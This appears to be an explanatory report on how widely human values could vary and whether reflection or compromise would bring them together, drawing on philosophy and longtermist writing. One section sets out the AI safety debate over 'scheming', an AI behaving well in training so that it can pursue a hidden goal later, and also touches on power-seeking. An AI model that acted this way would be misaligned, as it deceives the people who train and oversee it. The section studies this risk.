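# How many things could humans value, and would their moral views converge?

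## The argument and the ideas it uses

People care about many things and could come to care about many more. Philosophers and others who write about the long-term future disagree over how much this matters. Some argue that human values could vary so widely that a future shaped by whichever values prevail would be worth little, or at least far less than it might have been. Others expect that people will agree about most of what is important if they learn more and think longer, and that they will settle the rest by bargaining. Much of the dispute depends on old questions in ethics, such as whether there are moral truths to find. A newer idea is that technology may one day give people so much power that small disagreements have enormous results.

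Suppose two friends, Ruth and Owen, agree about nearly everything. They vote the same way and give to the same malaria charity. But Ruth thinks a life goes well when it feels good to the person living it, and Owen thinks it goes well when that person gets what they want. This difference almost never comes up, because a child who doesn't catch malaria is better off on both views. Now suppose each of them receives a galaxy and the technology to fill it with any kind of being. Ruth fills hers with minds in a steady state of bliss that have hardly any preferences. Owen fills his with minds that get everything they want but feel little, and each friend thinks the other has wasted a galaxy.

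*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, uses this pair of theories to show how agreement can decline as power grows. Even if Owen came round to Ruth's view, the two would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines believers in pleasure splitting over these questions, with one camp devoted to "hedonium-1" and another to "hedonium-2".

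The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario about how governments should handle advanced AI, proposes handing out galaxies. In its epilogue, every living person controls an equal share of the reachable universe. Some readers worried about what the other owners would do. One objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, and thought this would lose a very significant amount of possible value even with the scenario's bans on slavery and torture. Michael Dickens is more hopeful in Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), reasoning that if most people with good advice come to agree about ethics, most of the universe will be used well.

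### The premises

Set out step by step, the pessimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Humans could come to hold a vast range of final values, meaning things they care about for their own sake.
2. A world optimised for one value system is worth little by the standards of most others.
3. Neither reflection nor any other force will bring the values of those in power close to the right ones.
4. Compromise will not make up the difference.

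So an unconstrained future, where nobody keeps the ruling values close to any chosen set, would be bad, or far worse than it could be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the strongest early statement of the conclusion. It predicts that any future without a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, was thinking mainly of non-human minds, and he held that losing a single element of human values could be enough to make a future nearly worthless.

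Carlsmith asks why humans should be exempt. The usual example of an alien mind in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If a mind with slightly wrong values is as bad as that, and people's values differ slightly, then perhaps most people are paperclip maximisers from their neighbours' point of view. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion, and thinks that a great many humans would create a much better world than a paperclip maximiser would. But Carlsmith also points out that the obvious reply, that all humans would agree after enough reflection, is a convenient hypothesis that nobody had properly defended.

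Premise 1 is harmless on its own. For example, there are countless possible hobbies, and that makes nobody worse off. The problem comes from premise 2, which makes one person's ideal world close to worthless for most other people. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the settlement of space, takes an extreme form of this view, in which anyone who builds a utopia must get every important moral question right or nearly all the value is lost.

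The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the analogy that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet there are many aircraft because engineers were trying to build them. Wings also evolved more than once, without anyone trying to make them. So a narrow target is no obstacle if people aim at it well, or if some blind process happens to lead there. Premise 3 has to rule out both possibilities, which makes it the most demanding of the four premises.

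It also has opponents on both points. Dickens expects facts to eventually settle almost all moral disagreement, including much that now looks like a clash of basic values. On forces other than reflection, LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for relying on liberal institutions. Its example is Marx, who saw industrial capitalism heading for crisis and called for a radical transition. Instead, wages rose and political power spread, which LawAI credits to institutions that the early industrial nations already had. This is a stronger reason to doubt predictions of disaster than to expect anything close to the best possible future, since a society can avoid the worst outcomes and still fall far short of the best.

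Premise 3 concerns the values of *those in power*, who may be few. In the AI 2040 epilogue, some people buy other people's galaxies, and *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that today's distribution of wealth would become permanent in space. If that happened, broad moral agreement among everyone else might matter very little.

The argument includes premise 4 because people who disagree can still make deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a small moral trade in which Annie, who cares about recycling, agrees to stop littering if Bob, who cares about litter, starts to recycle. Both think this makes the world better. Ruth and Owen could do something similar by filling both galaxies with beings who both feel wonderful and get what they want. In a LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one commenter imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food for themselves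 and nobody minds if others starve. Their values conflict sharply, but they would all vote for a machine that feeds everyone.

The example works because a person can only eat so much. But if Ruth wants as much bliss as the available matter will yield, and Owen wants as much satisfied desire, any concession leaves whoever makes it with less of what they want. A mind that serves both purposes may not serve either especially well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade between insatiable values like these is unlikely to produce large gains.

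This report discusses premise 1 in the sections on what it means for the space of values to be large, on arbitrary goals, and on how far human values differ now. It discusses premise 2 in the section on small differences and great power, and premise 3 in the sections on reflection and on what would shape values if nobody steered. It covers premise 4 and the step to the conclusion in the section on what divergence would mean for the worth of the future. It assesses the argument as a whole in the closing section.

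### The vocabulary

A thing has *final value* for someone who cares about it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* for someone who wants it as a means to something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difference with a collector, who wants to own as many books as possible, and a reader, who buys books in order to be well read. The two may behave similarly in a bookshop, but with unlimited money the collector would fill warehouses with unread books, while the reader would stop at a decent library. Health and wealth are instrumentally useful to almost everyone, so people can agree on them without sharing any final values.

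A *value system* is all of a person's final values, together with the weights that settle conflicts between them. The weights matter as much as the values themselves. Classical utilitarians count happiness and suffering equally, while negative utilitarians give suffering far more weight or count nothing else. The two groups share many concerns today, and Carlsmith notes that they even think in similar ways. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. The *space of possible human values* is the set of all value systems that a human mind could come to hold, including those that nobody holds yet.

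An *idealisation* is an imagined improvement of someone's outlook, in which they know all the facts, have removed the contradictions in their views, and have thought for a very long time about what they value. Dickens gives an easy case. Donors will often give to one identifiable person sooner than to a larger group of unidentified people. But if they had to choose between helping that one person and helping the same person along with several others, with nobody identified, they would surely rather help them all, so the original preference looks like a mistake.

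In a less comfortable case, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask the reader to imagine buying a partner's birthday present. After countless years of ethical reflection, you might no longer be able to justify putting your partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. Should you then cancel the present? They suspect that people today would most commonly dismiss the idea of such reflection as confused, expect their present views to survive it, or see their reflective self as alien and unwelcome. People who strongly dislike what their reflective selves suggest probably won't do it.

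*Moral realism*, as MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, defines it, is the view that some claims about value are true whatever anyone happens to think. *Moral anti-realism* denies this. A realist about slavery holds that it would still be wrong if every person on Earth, including the enslaved, approved of it. An anti-realist may hate slavery just as much, but doesn't believe in a further fact that makes the hatred correct. The anti-realist view that comes up most in this debate is subjectivism, on which the better outcome, for a given person, is the one that person prefers or would prefer after some idealisation. (Academic philosophers often class subjectivism as a weak form of realism. Here it counts as anti-realism, because it makes value depend on what people want.)

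*Unconstrained future* is not a standard term. Here it means a future shaped by the values of whoever gains power, with no effort to keep those values close to any chosen set. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, uses a similar idea, futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated attempt to bring about the best outcomes. The two ideas differ because a government that devoted itself to preserving the values of 2026 forever would constrain the future without aiming at the best one. An unconstrained future can still have laws, such as bans on slavery and torture, that limit what the owner of a galaxy may do but not what the owner values.

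### Three meanings of "bad"

Someone who calls the future bad may mean that it is worse than nothing, worth about nothing, or good but far below its potential. These claims are very different, and writers switch between them without saying so.

*No Easy Eutopia* scores possible futures by how good they are. Extinction, with no worthwhile successor to humanity, scores 0. The best feasible future, which is roughly what humanity would get if things went better than in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, scores 1. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, and gambles with other odds define the other scores between 0 and 1.

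A future worse than nothing scores below 0. One example might be a civilisation that ran on the misery of trillions of minds. A universe of paperclips with nobody in it scores about 0, since it is hardly better or worse than extinction. A future that is good but far below its potential could score 0.1, or one millionth, and still be a marvellous place to live.

A marvellous future could score as little as one in a million if vastly better futures are possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, hardly any suffering and a restored natural world. They also count about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would score only about one twenty-billionth. Answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion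 Thread*, Moorhouse concedes that such figures don't convey how good life in these futures could feel. The joy and freedom in a "near-zero" world would be entirely real, and could far exceed all the good in human history so far. A tiny score shows only that something vastly better was possible. To judge whether a future is worth almost nothing, it is better to compare it with something familiar, such as another century of the world as it is.

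The four premises don't support these conclusions equally. They don't imply that the future would be worse than nothing. Rulers who don't share your values will neglect what you care about, but neglect alone leaves the universe empty rather than cruel. To reach a negative value, the pessimist has to add a source of active harm, such as suffering as a by-product of other projects, or threats that somebody carries out. The conclusion that the future would be worth about nothing requires a severe form of premise 2, in which other people's ideal worlds contain almost nothing you value. Yudkowsky accepts this severe form, and expects a future so dull and pointless that nobody would mourn its loss. MacAskill defends the milder claim that the future would fall far below its potential, and estimates that a surviving humanity can expect 5–10% of the value of the best future.

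### Bad by what standard?

A future can only be bad by some standard, and there are at least three possible standards: a person's present values, the values that person would have after reflection, and the moral truth, if there is one. The phrase "the right ones" in Premise 3 means something different under each standard.

If we judge the future by everyone's present values, premise 3 is almost trivially true, because no future society can adopt everybody's current preferences at once. Ruth especially wants Ruth not to starve, and Owen especially wants Owen not to starve. This standard also counts moral progress as a loss. A contented slaveholder of 1750 who saw the present day would have concluded that values had gone badly wrong. On the other hand, present values can be easy to satisfy. Moorhouse describes a person who wants only their own part of the universe to be as they like it and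 the rest to be free of anything repugnant. Such a person can let strangers run nearly all of it and still call the future great, so premise 2 is false for them.

If the standard is what a person would value after reflection, the slaveholder may no longer have a complaint, provided that reflection would have turned the slaveholder against slavery. Premise 3 then becomes a prediction about where different people's reflection would lead. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by its own standards, and argues that there is probably more than one. One endpoint might be a universe full of happy life, and another might be a universe with no life, for people whose only aim is to minimise suffering. People at either endpoint would think their moral progress was complete, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that you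 would have ended up there too. Yudkowsky makes a related argument against simply letting values change. A change is an improvement only by some criterion, and the criterion humans use exists, as far as anyone knows, only in human brains.

If moral truth is the standard, the same verdict applies to everybody. Ruth and Owen can't both be right, and they may both be wrong. A future could be a failure even if it delights everyone in it, or a success even if it appals everyone now alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill think realism makes people more likely to come to share the same moral beliefs, because there is something for them to discover, but less likely to act on those beliefs, because the truth may be remote from anything humans want. Under subjectivism, what Ruth ought to do is never far from what she wants, but there is much less reason to expect her and Owen to want the same thing. Premise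 3 could therefore be true on either view, mainly because of weak motivation if realism is right and mainly because of disagreement if it isn't.

MacAskill suggests that when a realist speaks of the correct moral view, anti-realists can usually think instead of the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. This translation works well enough for one person, but it can fail when two people disagree. If Ruth and Owen still call each other's galaxies worthless after all their reflection, a realist has to say that at least one of them is mistaken, while a subjectivist can accept each verdict as true for the person who gives it.

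## What it means for the space of values to be large

The pessimistic argument assumes that humans could come to hold a vast range of final values. "Could" has at least four meanings in this claim, and "vast" has three. On some of these readings, the claim is plainly true but gives little support to the pessimist's conclusion.

### Four senses of "possible"

In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher mentions a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure people get from scratching their knees. This value system is *logically possible*, since it contains no contradiction and some mind could hold it. It is less clear whether it is *psychologically possible* for a human, since perhaps nobody could sincerely care only about knee-scratching for a whole lifetime. Even if a few people could, the value system may not be *reachable*, because there may be no route from present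 societies to one that lives this way. And if there is a route, humanity may be so unlikely to take it that nobody needs to plan for it.

Premise 1 is about psychological possibility. The pessimist's conclusion is about what is *likely*, so something has to connect the two. (The boundaries can also move. If people learn to redesign their own brains, they may reach values that no human mind could hold today.)

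The best-known claim about the range of possible goals is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which concerns only logical possibility. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

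The thesis is compatible with moral realism. Even if some moral truths would move anyone who fully understood them, a very intelligent machine could plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them, and so remain unmoved. We can't infer from this whether humans have that faculty, or what they would come to care about if they used it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about "logically possible" agents, and a footnote adds that it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. The same paper describes human minds as "a small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all minds. The thesis could be true even if every human had the same values, because it requires only that other possible minds differ, and it could be false even if humans disagreed about everything.

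Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to claim more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from "a clever machine could have almost any goal" to "a clever machine's goals are unrelated to its intelligence", and from there to near-certain disaster. The post reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship between intelligence and goals, or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording evidently mattered, but the confusion is understandable because many people use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The post is right that an argument that something is possible has almost no bearing on how likely it is. Bostrom's remark that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple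 goal than one with humanlike values is a claim about likelihood, so it needs its own evidence.

Bostrom's other main thesis is that some things, such as resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar gap in this thesis. Thorstad, for example, has many goals that money would help with, but also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, so it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught.

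People have many values at once, and what they do depends on how those values combine. Someone who loves counting sand may also love their children and be a good neighbour. So the fact that people could value many strange things doesn't show that they could have many strange *value systems*.

### A map of the values within reach

Danaher asks how human values might change. He calls the full set of possible axiologies, or accounts of what is good and bad, the "axiological possibility space". An axiology has four parts: a list of goods and bads, a list of the beings who count morally, a ranking of both, and an attitude towards each good. Two societies might both prize ancient forests but differ in their attitude towards them, with one planting as many trees as it could and the other fencing off the forests it had.

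Danaher thinks the space of possible values is probably "much larger than anyone can really imagine", but sets most of it aside as uninteresting. Psychology may limit it. According to moral foundations theory, for instance, human morality has five or six basic dimensions, and according to a rival theory, every moral system combines solutions to seven kinds of cooperation problem. Logic may also rule out some combinations of values, such as a society that maximises both freedom and equality. Historical and anthropological studies show which combinations people have lived by. Imagination is a poor guide to what people could value, because they find it hard to imagine moral outlooks very different from their own, including ones that were once normal. For a very long time, for example, most societies regarded slaves and women as morally inferior.

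A society can move through the space by admitting beings to the circle of moral concern or expelling them from it, by adding or dropping goods, or by changing its rankings. Danaher cites the historian Ian Morris, who traces values to the way a society gets its energy. Farming societies relied on manual labour, often by slaves, and came to justify steep inequality. Societies that run on fossil fuels use machines for much of that work and tend to be more politically equal. If Morris is right, people with much the same minds can come to hold very different values when their circumstances change, so the range of values people could hold is wider than any one society shows.

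Danaher uses a triangle to describe the values societies might hold in the coming decades. Its corners are three imaginary societies that prize the problem-solving ability of individuals, groups and machines respectively, and each has values to match. Real societies fall somewhere in between. A country halfway between the individual and group corners, for example, would mix self-reliance with the values that hold groups together.

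Danaher calls this informed speculation, and it leaves out a great deal. A society's devotion to its dead or its forests, for example, has no obvious place on a triangle about intelligence. The triangle also describes societies, which can contain people with opposed value systems, and it gives no probabilities. The method of starting from present societies and considering what could change them is more useful. Danaher leaves open whether it would show that good futures are less narrow and fragile than some people fear, or that their fears are right.

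### Count, distance and probability

Someone who calls the space of values large may mean that it contains many value systems, that those systems are far apart, or that many of them have a real chance of being realised.

The number of value systems is the easiest measure of size to inflate, because it depends on how finely we distinguish them. Danaher's examples of possible goods include pleasure, satisfied desire, knowledge, friendship, beauty, education, health, money, family and food. If a value system is just a way of dividing 100 points among these ten, there are about 4.3 trillion value systems. With 1,000 points there are nearly 3 billion trillion, even though nobody values anything new. The finer scale only separates people who give friendship 30.0% of the weight from people who give it 30.1%, a difference they couldn't detect in themselves. A coarser description shrinks the number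 just as easily. If we sort people only by whether they care about anyone besides themselves, there are two value systems.

How far apart two people's values are depends on how you measure the distance. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us because we are used to comparing humans with humans. In the space of all possible minds they are close together, and their brains would look nearly identical. But as Bostrom notes, small visible differences in a brain can have profound effects. The pessimistic argument measures distance by outcomes, meaning how much of what you value would survive in somebody else's ideal world. By that measure, Ruth and Owen, whose views are close in a philosophy seminar, are much further apart once they own galaxies.

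Probability can make an enormous space small for practical purposes. Imagine 1,000,000 value systems, one of which will come to rule the future. Ten of them share 99% of the probability equally, and the other 999,990 share the remaining 1% equally. A standard way to summarise this is the *effective number*, the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain. It is the exponential of the entropy:

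N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of value system i. Each of the ten favourites has a probability of 0.099, and together they contribute about 2.29 to the entropy. The other 999,990 each have a probability of about one in a hundred million, and together they contribute only about 0.18. The total is 2.47, and its exponential, the effective number of systems, is about 12. If all million systems were equally likely, the effective number would be a million. Both cases have a million possible systems, so the count alone doesn't show what will happen.

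The effective number also depends on how finely we describe values, which is a weakness. If we split every value system into a thousand equally likely variants that differ only in the third decimal place, the effective number rises from about 12 to about 12,000. To avoid this, we again have to account for the distance between value systems.

Suppose your value system and that of the future's rulers are picked independently from the million, with the probabilities above, and count any mismatch involving a rare system as a total loss. If the ten favourites are close together, so that by the standards of each, the ideal worlds of the other nine are 95% as good as its own, you can expect on average about 94% of the value you would get from your own ideal world. If they are far apart, so that the figure is 1% instead of 95%, you can expect only about 11%, nearly all of it from the chance that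 the rulers share your exact system. The count and the effective number are the same in both cases. Splitting the systems into trivial variants no longer makes much difference to the result, since the holder of one variant would be almost perfectly happy with a world designed for another.

The rare value systems can matter too, even though they end up in power only 1% of the time in this example. If some of them would lead to a future much worse than nothing, that 1% could be the most important part of the calculation.

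### The base-rate argument

According to one argument, the size of the space makes an extremely good future fantastically improbable, so we would need extraordinary evidence to expect one. Almost every way of arranging the atoms in a galaxy would make it a worthless place, such as a cloud of gas or a heap of rubble, and extremely good arrangements are a minute share of the total. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned working draft, sets out this argument along with some objections, and includes a guess that the share is far below one in 100 factorial, a number with 158 digits.

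The argument would count against things we know exist, such as toasters, because almost no arrangements of matter contain a working one. It also counts against terrible futures as strongly as wonderful ones, since a galaxy full of torture chambers is a rare arrangement too. At most, it could support the claim that the future will have almost no value, good or bad.

One reply in the draft uses a shuffled pack of cards, which can come out in 52 factorial orders, or about 8 followed by 67 zeros. Any exact order is extremely improbable beforehand, but once the cards are on the table you can easily be 90% sure what the order is. Suppose someone reading the cards reports the right order 90% of the time and otherwise reports a wrong order at random. Before the report, the reported order had only a one in 52 factorial chance of being the true one. But if any other order were true, the reader would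 have been similarly unlikely to make the exact mistake that leads to this report. The two tiny probabilities cancel, so you should be 90% confident in the reported order.

So ordinary evidence can overcome a tiny starting probability. But in this example the evidence comes after the deal, and nobody has seen the long-term future. Before a fair shuffle, it would be foolish to bet on any particular order. To answer the base-rate argument, we need evidence that is available in advance.

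We sometimes have such evidence about cards. A new pack comes sorted by suit and rank, which is only one of 52 factorial possible orders. You can still predict it before opening the box, because you know how the manufacturer arranges the cards.

This is also why Moorhouse and MacAskill's reply, that aircraft are common because engineers aim at flight, is the better one. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, traces the same mistake to creationists who compare the evolution of a protein to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747. They calculate the odds of getting everything right in a single random draw, which Gyges compares to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Natural selection instead keeps what works and builds on it.

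Gyges adds that things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins humans use to see red and green are about 96% similar. Getting the green one from nothing would be very hard, but getting it from the red one is fairly easy. Selection can make this kind of change through a series of small improvements, however large the space of possibilities, but it can't make a large improvement in a single jump.

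That condition matters for the future because, if value is fragile as Yudkowsky claims, there are cliffs. Small improvements to a mediocre world would then bring hardly any reward until the very last one, and no blind process would find the summit by climbing. People might still get there by deliberately aiming at it. But aircraft designers had the advantage that everyone could agree whether a machine had left the ground, whereas Ruth and Owen can't even agree on whose galaxy is a success. Aiming defeats the base-rate argument only if people aim at the right thing and can tell when they are getting closer, and according to premise 3 they won't.

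The draft's last objection is that the argument proves too much. If God told you that the universe would end up optimised for the best thing, you would be surprised, but surely not as surprised as you would be by a one-in-100-factorial event. So hardly anyone who makes the argument really believes the probability it implies. This doesn't establish the right probability, but it is a fair sign that people already rely on what they know about how futures come about.

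### The dispute over counting AI goals

AI safety researchers have been having the same debate about machines. Some worry about "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue a hidden goal later. In an earlier report, Carlsmith set out an argument that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that did well in training without scheming would need fairly specific goals. If so, training should produce a schemer, other things equal.

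Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Neural networks trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learn to add numbers they haven't seen. By the logic of counting, they should instead memorise the examples and fail on the rest of the 100 million possible sums, because the functions that do this outnumber those that add correctly by a factor too large for ordinary software to compute.

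Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues which shows that the bad networks exist. Goldstein's team rewarded image classifiers for failing on new data, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training misses these networks, even though many are close to the one it finds, which was right 98.5% of the time on new examples.

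Belrose and Pope say the error comes from the principle of indifference, the rule that you should treat all outcomes as equally likely when you have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how you divide up the outcomes. It can even make every event 50% likely, if the only two outcomes you count are that it happens and that it doesn't. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That conclusion is much stronger than the parody can support. The parody removes one reason to expect scheming, but a low estimate needs positive evidence that training steers away from scheming.

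Critics answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued for counting the ways to build a function inside a network rather than the functions themselves. A simple function takes up little of the network and leaves the rest free to vary, so a great many networks implement it. By this count, the networks that learn addition easily outnumber the others, and the parody fails. The worry about scheming might still hold, because "pursue some goal or other" may also be simple to build.

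Others doubted that this was still counting. One participant in a later discussion of the essay asked what the number of options adds to the argument if simple options get more weight. The same participant pointed to a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). An AI that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level learned to run right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would have fitted those rounds equally well. An opponent replied that such a simple AI was incapable of scheming, so its good behaviour was little evidence of how machines that can scheme would behave.

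By May 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. A LessWrong post of that month, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem that "random" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to pick. If you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a random straight line across the circle, the probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you pick the line. It is 1/3 if you pick the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random.

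One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of picking goals. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces clever animals with legs all the time. The author still agreed that counting arguments provide *some* evidence. Belrose had earlier defended "no evidence" as a fair description of a negligible amount, so the disagreement is now about how much evidence these arguments provide.

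The commenter conceded at least as much. Using numbers invented on the spot, the commenter put the chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10 to the power of 9,999. Training on human data raised this to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. On this account, knowledge of the training process replaces the estimate based on counting possible networks. How well anyone understands that process remains in dispute. Gyges expects small steps from existing systems to remain fairly predictable. Thorstad argues that broad training narrows the ways a system's goals can go wrong, and that no known case comes close to the kind of error that would make a machine disempower humanity. The post's author distrusts confident predictions in either direction.

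Human values aren't picked at random either, since children get them from their genes, their parents and the people around them. Billions of people have been through this process, and how they turned out is better evidence than any count of possible value systems. But they all grew up with limited power over the world and their own minds, and it is much less clear what this process would produce without those limits.

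## What arbitrary goals show

Some people with ordinary genes, parents and neighbours have devoted themselves to odd things. In 2014 the shoe designer Stuart Weitzman paid about $9.5 million for a one-cent magenta stamp from British Guiana. Ashrita Furman, who managed a health-food shop in New York, has set hundreds of Guinness World Records, including one for somersaulting more than twelve miles. In the fifth century Simeon Stylites lived on top of a pillar in Syria for over thirty years.

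Cases like these seem to support premise 1. The goals look *arbitrary*, meaning that their objects seem to have no worth apart from someone's having adopted them. The argument goes like this:

1. People devote themselves to goals with no evident worth.
2. The objects of these goals could have been almost anything.
3. So humans could care about almost anything.

The pessimist needs a conclusion about final values, the things people value for their own sake. But people can pursue a goal for decades because of something else it brings them.

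### Collectors, record-breakers and saints

Furman, Simeon and Weitzman probably didn't want somersaults, pillars or magenta paper purely for their own sake, though nobody can be sure what moved them. Furman became a follower of the guru Sri Chinmoy as a young man, and describes his records as a way of practising his faith. Simeon went up the pillar to be closer to God, and also to escape the crowds who came for his prayers. Weitzman had collected stamps as a boy. Once he owned the British Guiana stamp, he drew a stiletto shoe on the back, where earlier owners had left their own marks.

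Whether a goal has "evident worth" also depends on who is looking. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin 2023) describes several people walking into a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wrong bin, a botanist notices rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective notices signs of a possible crime. Their expertise leads them to see different things, but everything they see is really there. Kirwin, who is a realist about value, thinks tastes work in the same way. Someone who loves classical music is good at hearing what is valuable in it, and someone who prefers the blues has a different skill. Stamps may have a worth that you can't see because you have never learned to look at them.

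Kirwin's evidence is what it feels like to acquire or lose a taste. Coming to like Rothko's paintings felt to Kirwin like noticing a depth that had always been there. Kirwin also used to enjoy odd European films, now watches crime series, and regards this change as the loss of an ability. But anti-realists can explain these feelings too, as Kirwin accepts. Even many realists, such as Thomas Nagel, think that optional pursuits get their value from our interest in them.

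If Kirwin is right, people's odd pursuits show that the world contains many kinds of good and that each person sees only some of them. Human values could then vary widely, though not without limit, and much of the variety would be harmless. Someone who prefers vanilla ice cream needn't think that people who prefer peanut-butter-cup are mistaken. Some conflicts would remain. Kirwin suspects that learning to appreciate opera fully would weaken a person's socialist commitments, so that nobody could see both goods clearly at once.

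The second step of the argument, that the objects could have been almost anything, is exaggerated. People collect even sand, but they keep labelled samples from different beaches rather than hoarding identical grains. A good collection needs kinds that people can tell apart, some of them hard to find, and it helps if other collectors will be impressed. Guinness wants measurable records that other people can try to break. A vast number of objects would still do, but people choose objects for what they can do with them.

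### Imagined eccentrics

Real people always have other motives in the background, so philosophers have invented people who don't. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought a desire could rest on a false belief but couldn't itself be false, because a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. He didn't think people actually had such a preference. In a later book he asked whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement, and plainly expected the answer to be no.

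In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls held that what is good for a person depends on the plan of life it would be rational for that person to follow, and he accepted the awkward consequence that counting grass really is good for this man. He also said that we would be surprised to meet such a man and would look for some other explanation of his behavior, such as neurosis. The man is an exception to Rawls's own view, proposed in the same part of the book, that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities become more complex.

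In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues against Hume by imagining a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows how much it will hurt and that the calendar is only a convention. Since the man has no false beliefs, Parfit concludes that a preference can be irrational without resting on one.

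Allan Gibbard imagines a Caligula who wants to make other people suffer and is perfectly consistent. Gibbard was replying to Christine Korsgaard's argument that anyone who values anything must, to be consistent, value humanity. If such a person is possible, morality requires more than consistency.

These authors asked whether a strange goal would be irrational, or whether it would give its holder reasons to act. None of them claimed that humans could have such goals, and imagining a person who has one doesn't show that such a person could exist. So the cases bear on what is logically possible, whereas premise 1 is about human psychology.

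Sharon Street comes closest to bridging this gap, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street calls these characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" and defends Humean constructivism, the view that your reasons for action follow from your own values once you know the facts. On this view, a fully consistent Caligula has reason to torture people. Most people find this very hard to accept, but Street replies that the eccentrics seem less absurd once we imagine them in detail.

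In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell explains how Street fills in Parfit's case. If the man started caring about his pain when Tuesday arrived, his earlier selves would be in conflict with his Tuesday self. So Street imagines someone called Indy, who stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. Because of a bizarre evolutionary history, Indy goes through a weekly cycle in which pain doesn't trouble him on Tuesdays, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. It therefore makes perfect sense for Indy to book his operations for Tuesdays.

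Chappell replies that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when a machine would convince him that it was Wednesday so that his detachment wouldn't help. If he chooses Wednesday, he is trying to suffer as little as possible, like anyone else. If he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's original man.

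This is a problem for using eccentrics to support premise 1. Street made the man more believable by giving him an unusual nervous system, which turned a bizarre value into a familiar one. Indy's evolutionary history also differs from ours. Something similar may happen to other eccentrics when we fill in the details. A believable Caligula, for instance, probably enjoys power or wants revenge.

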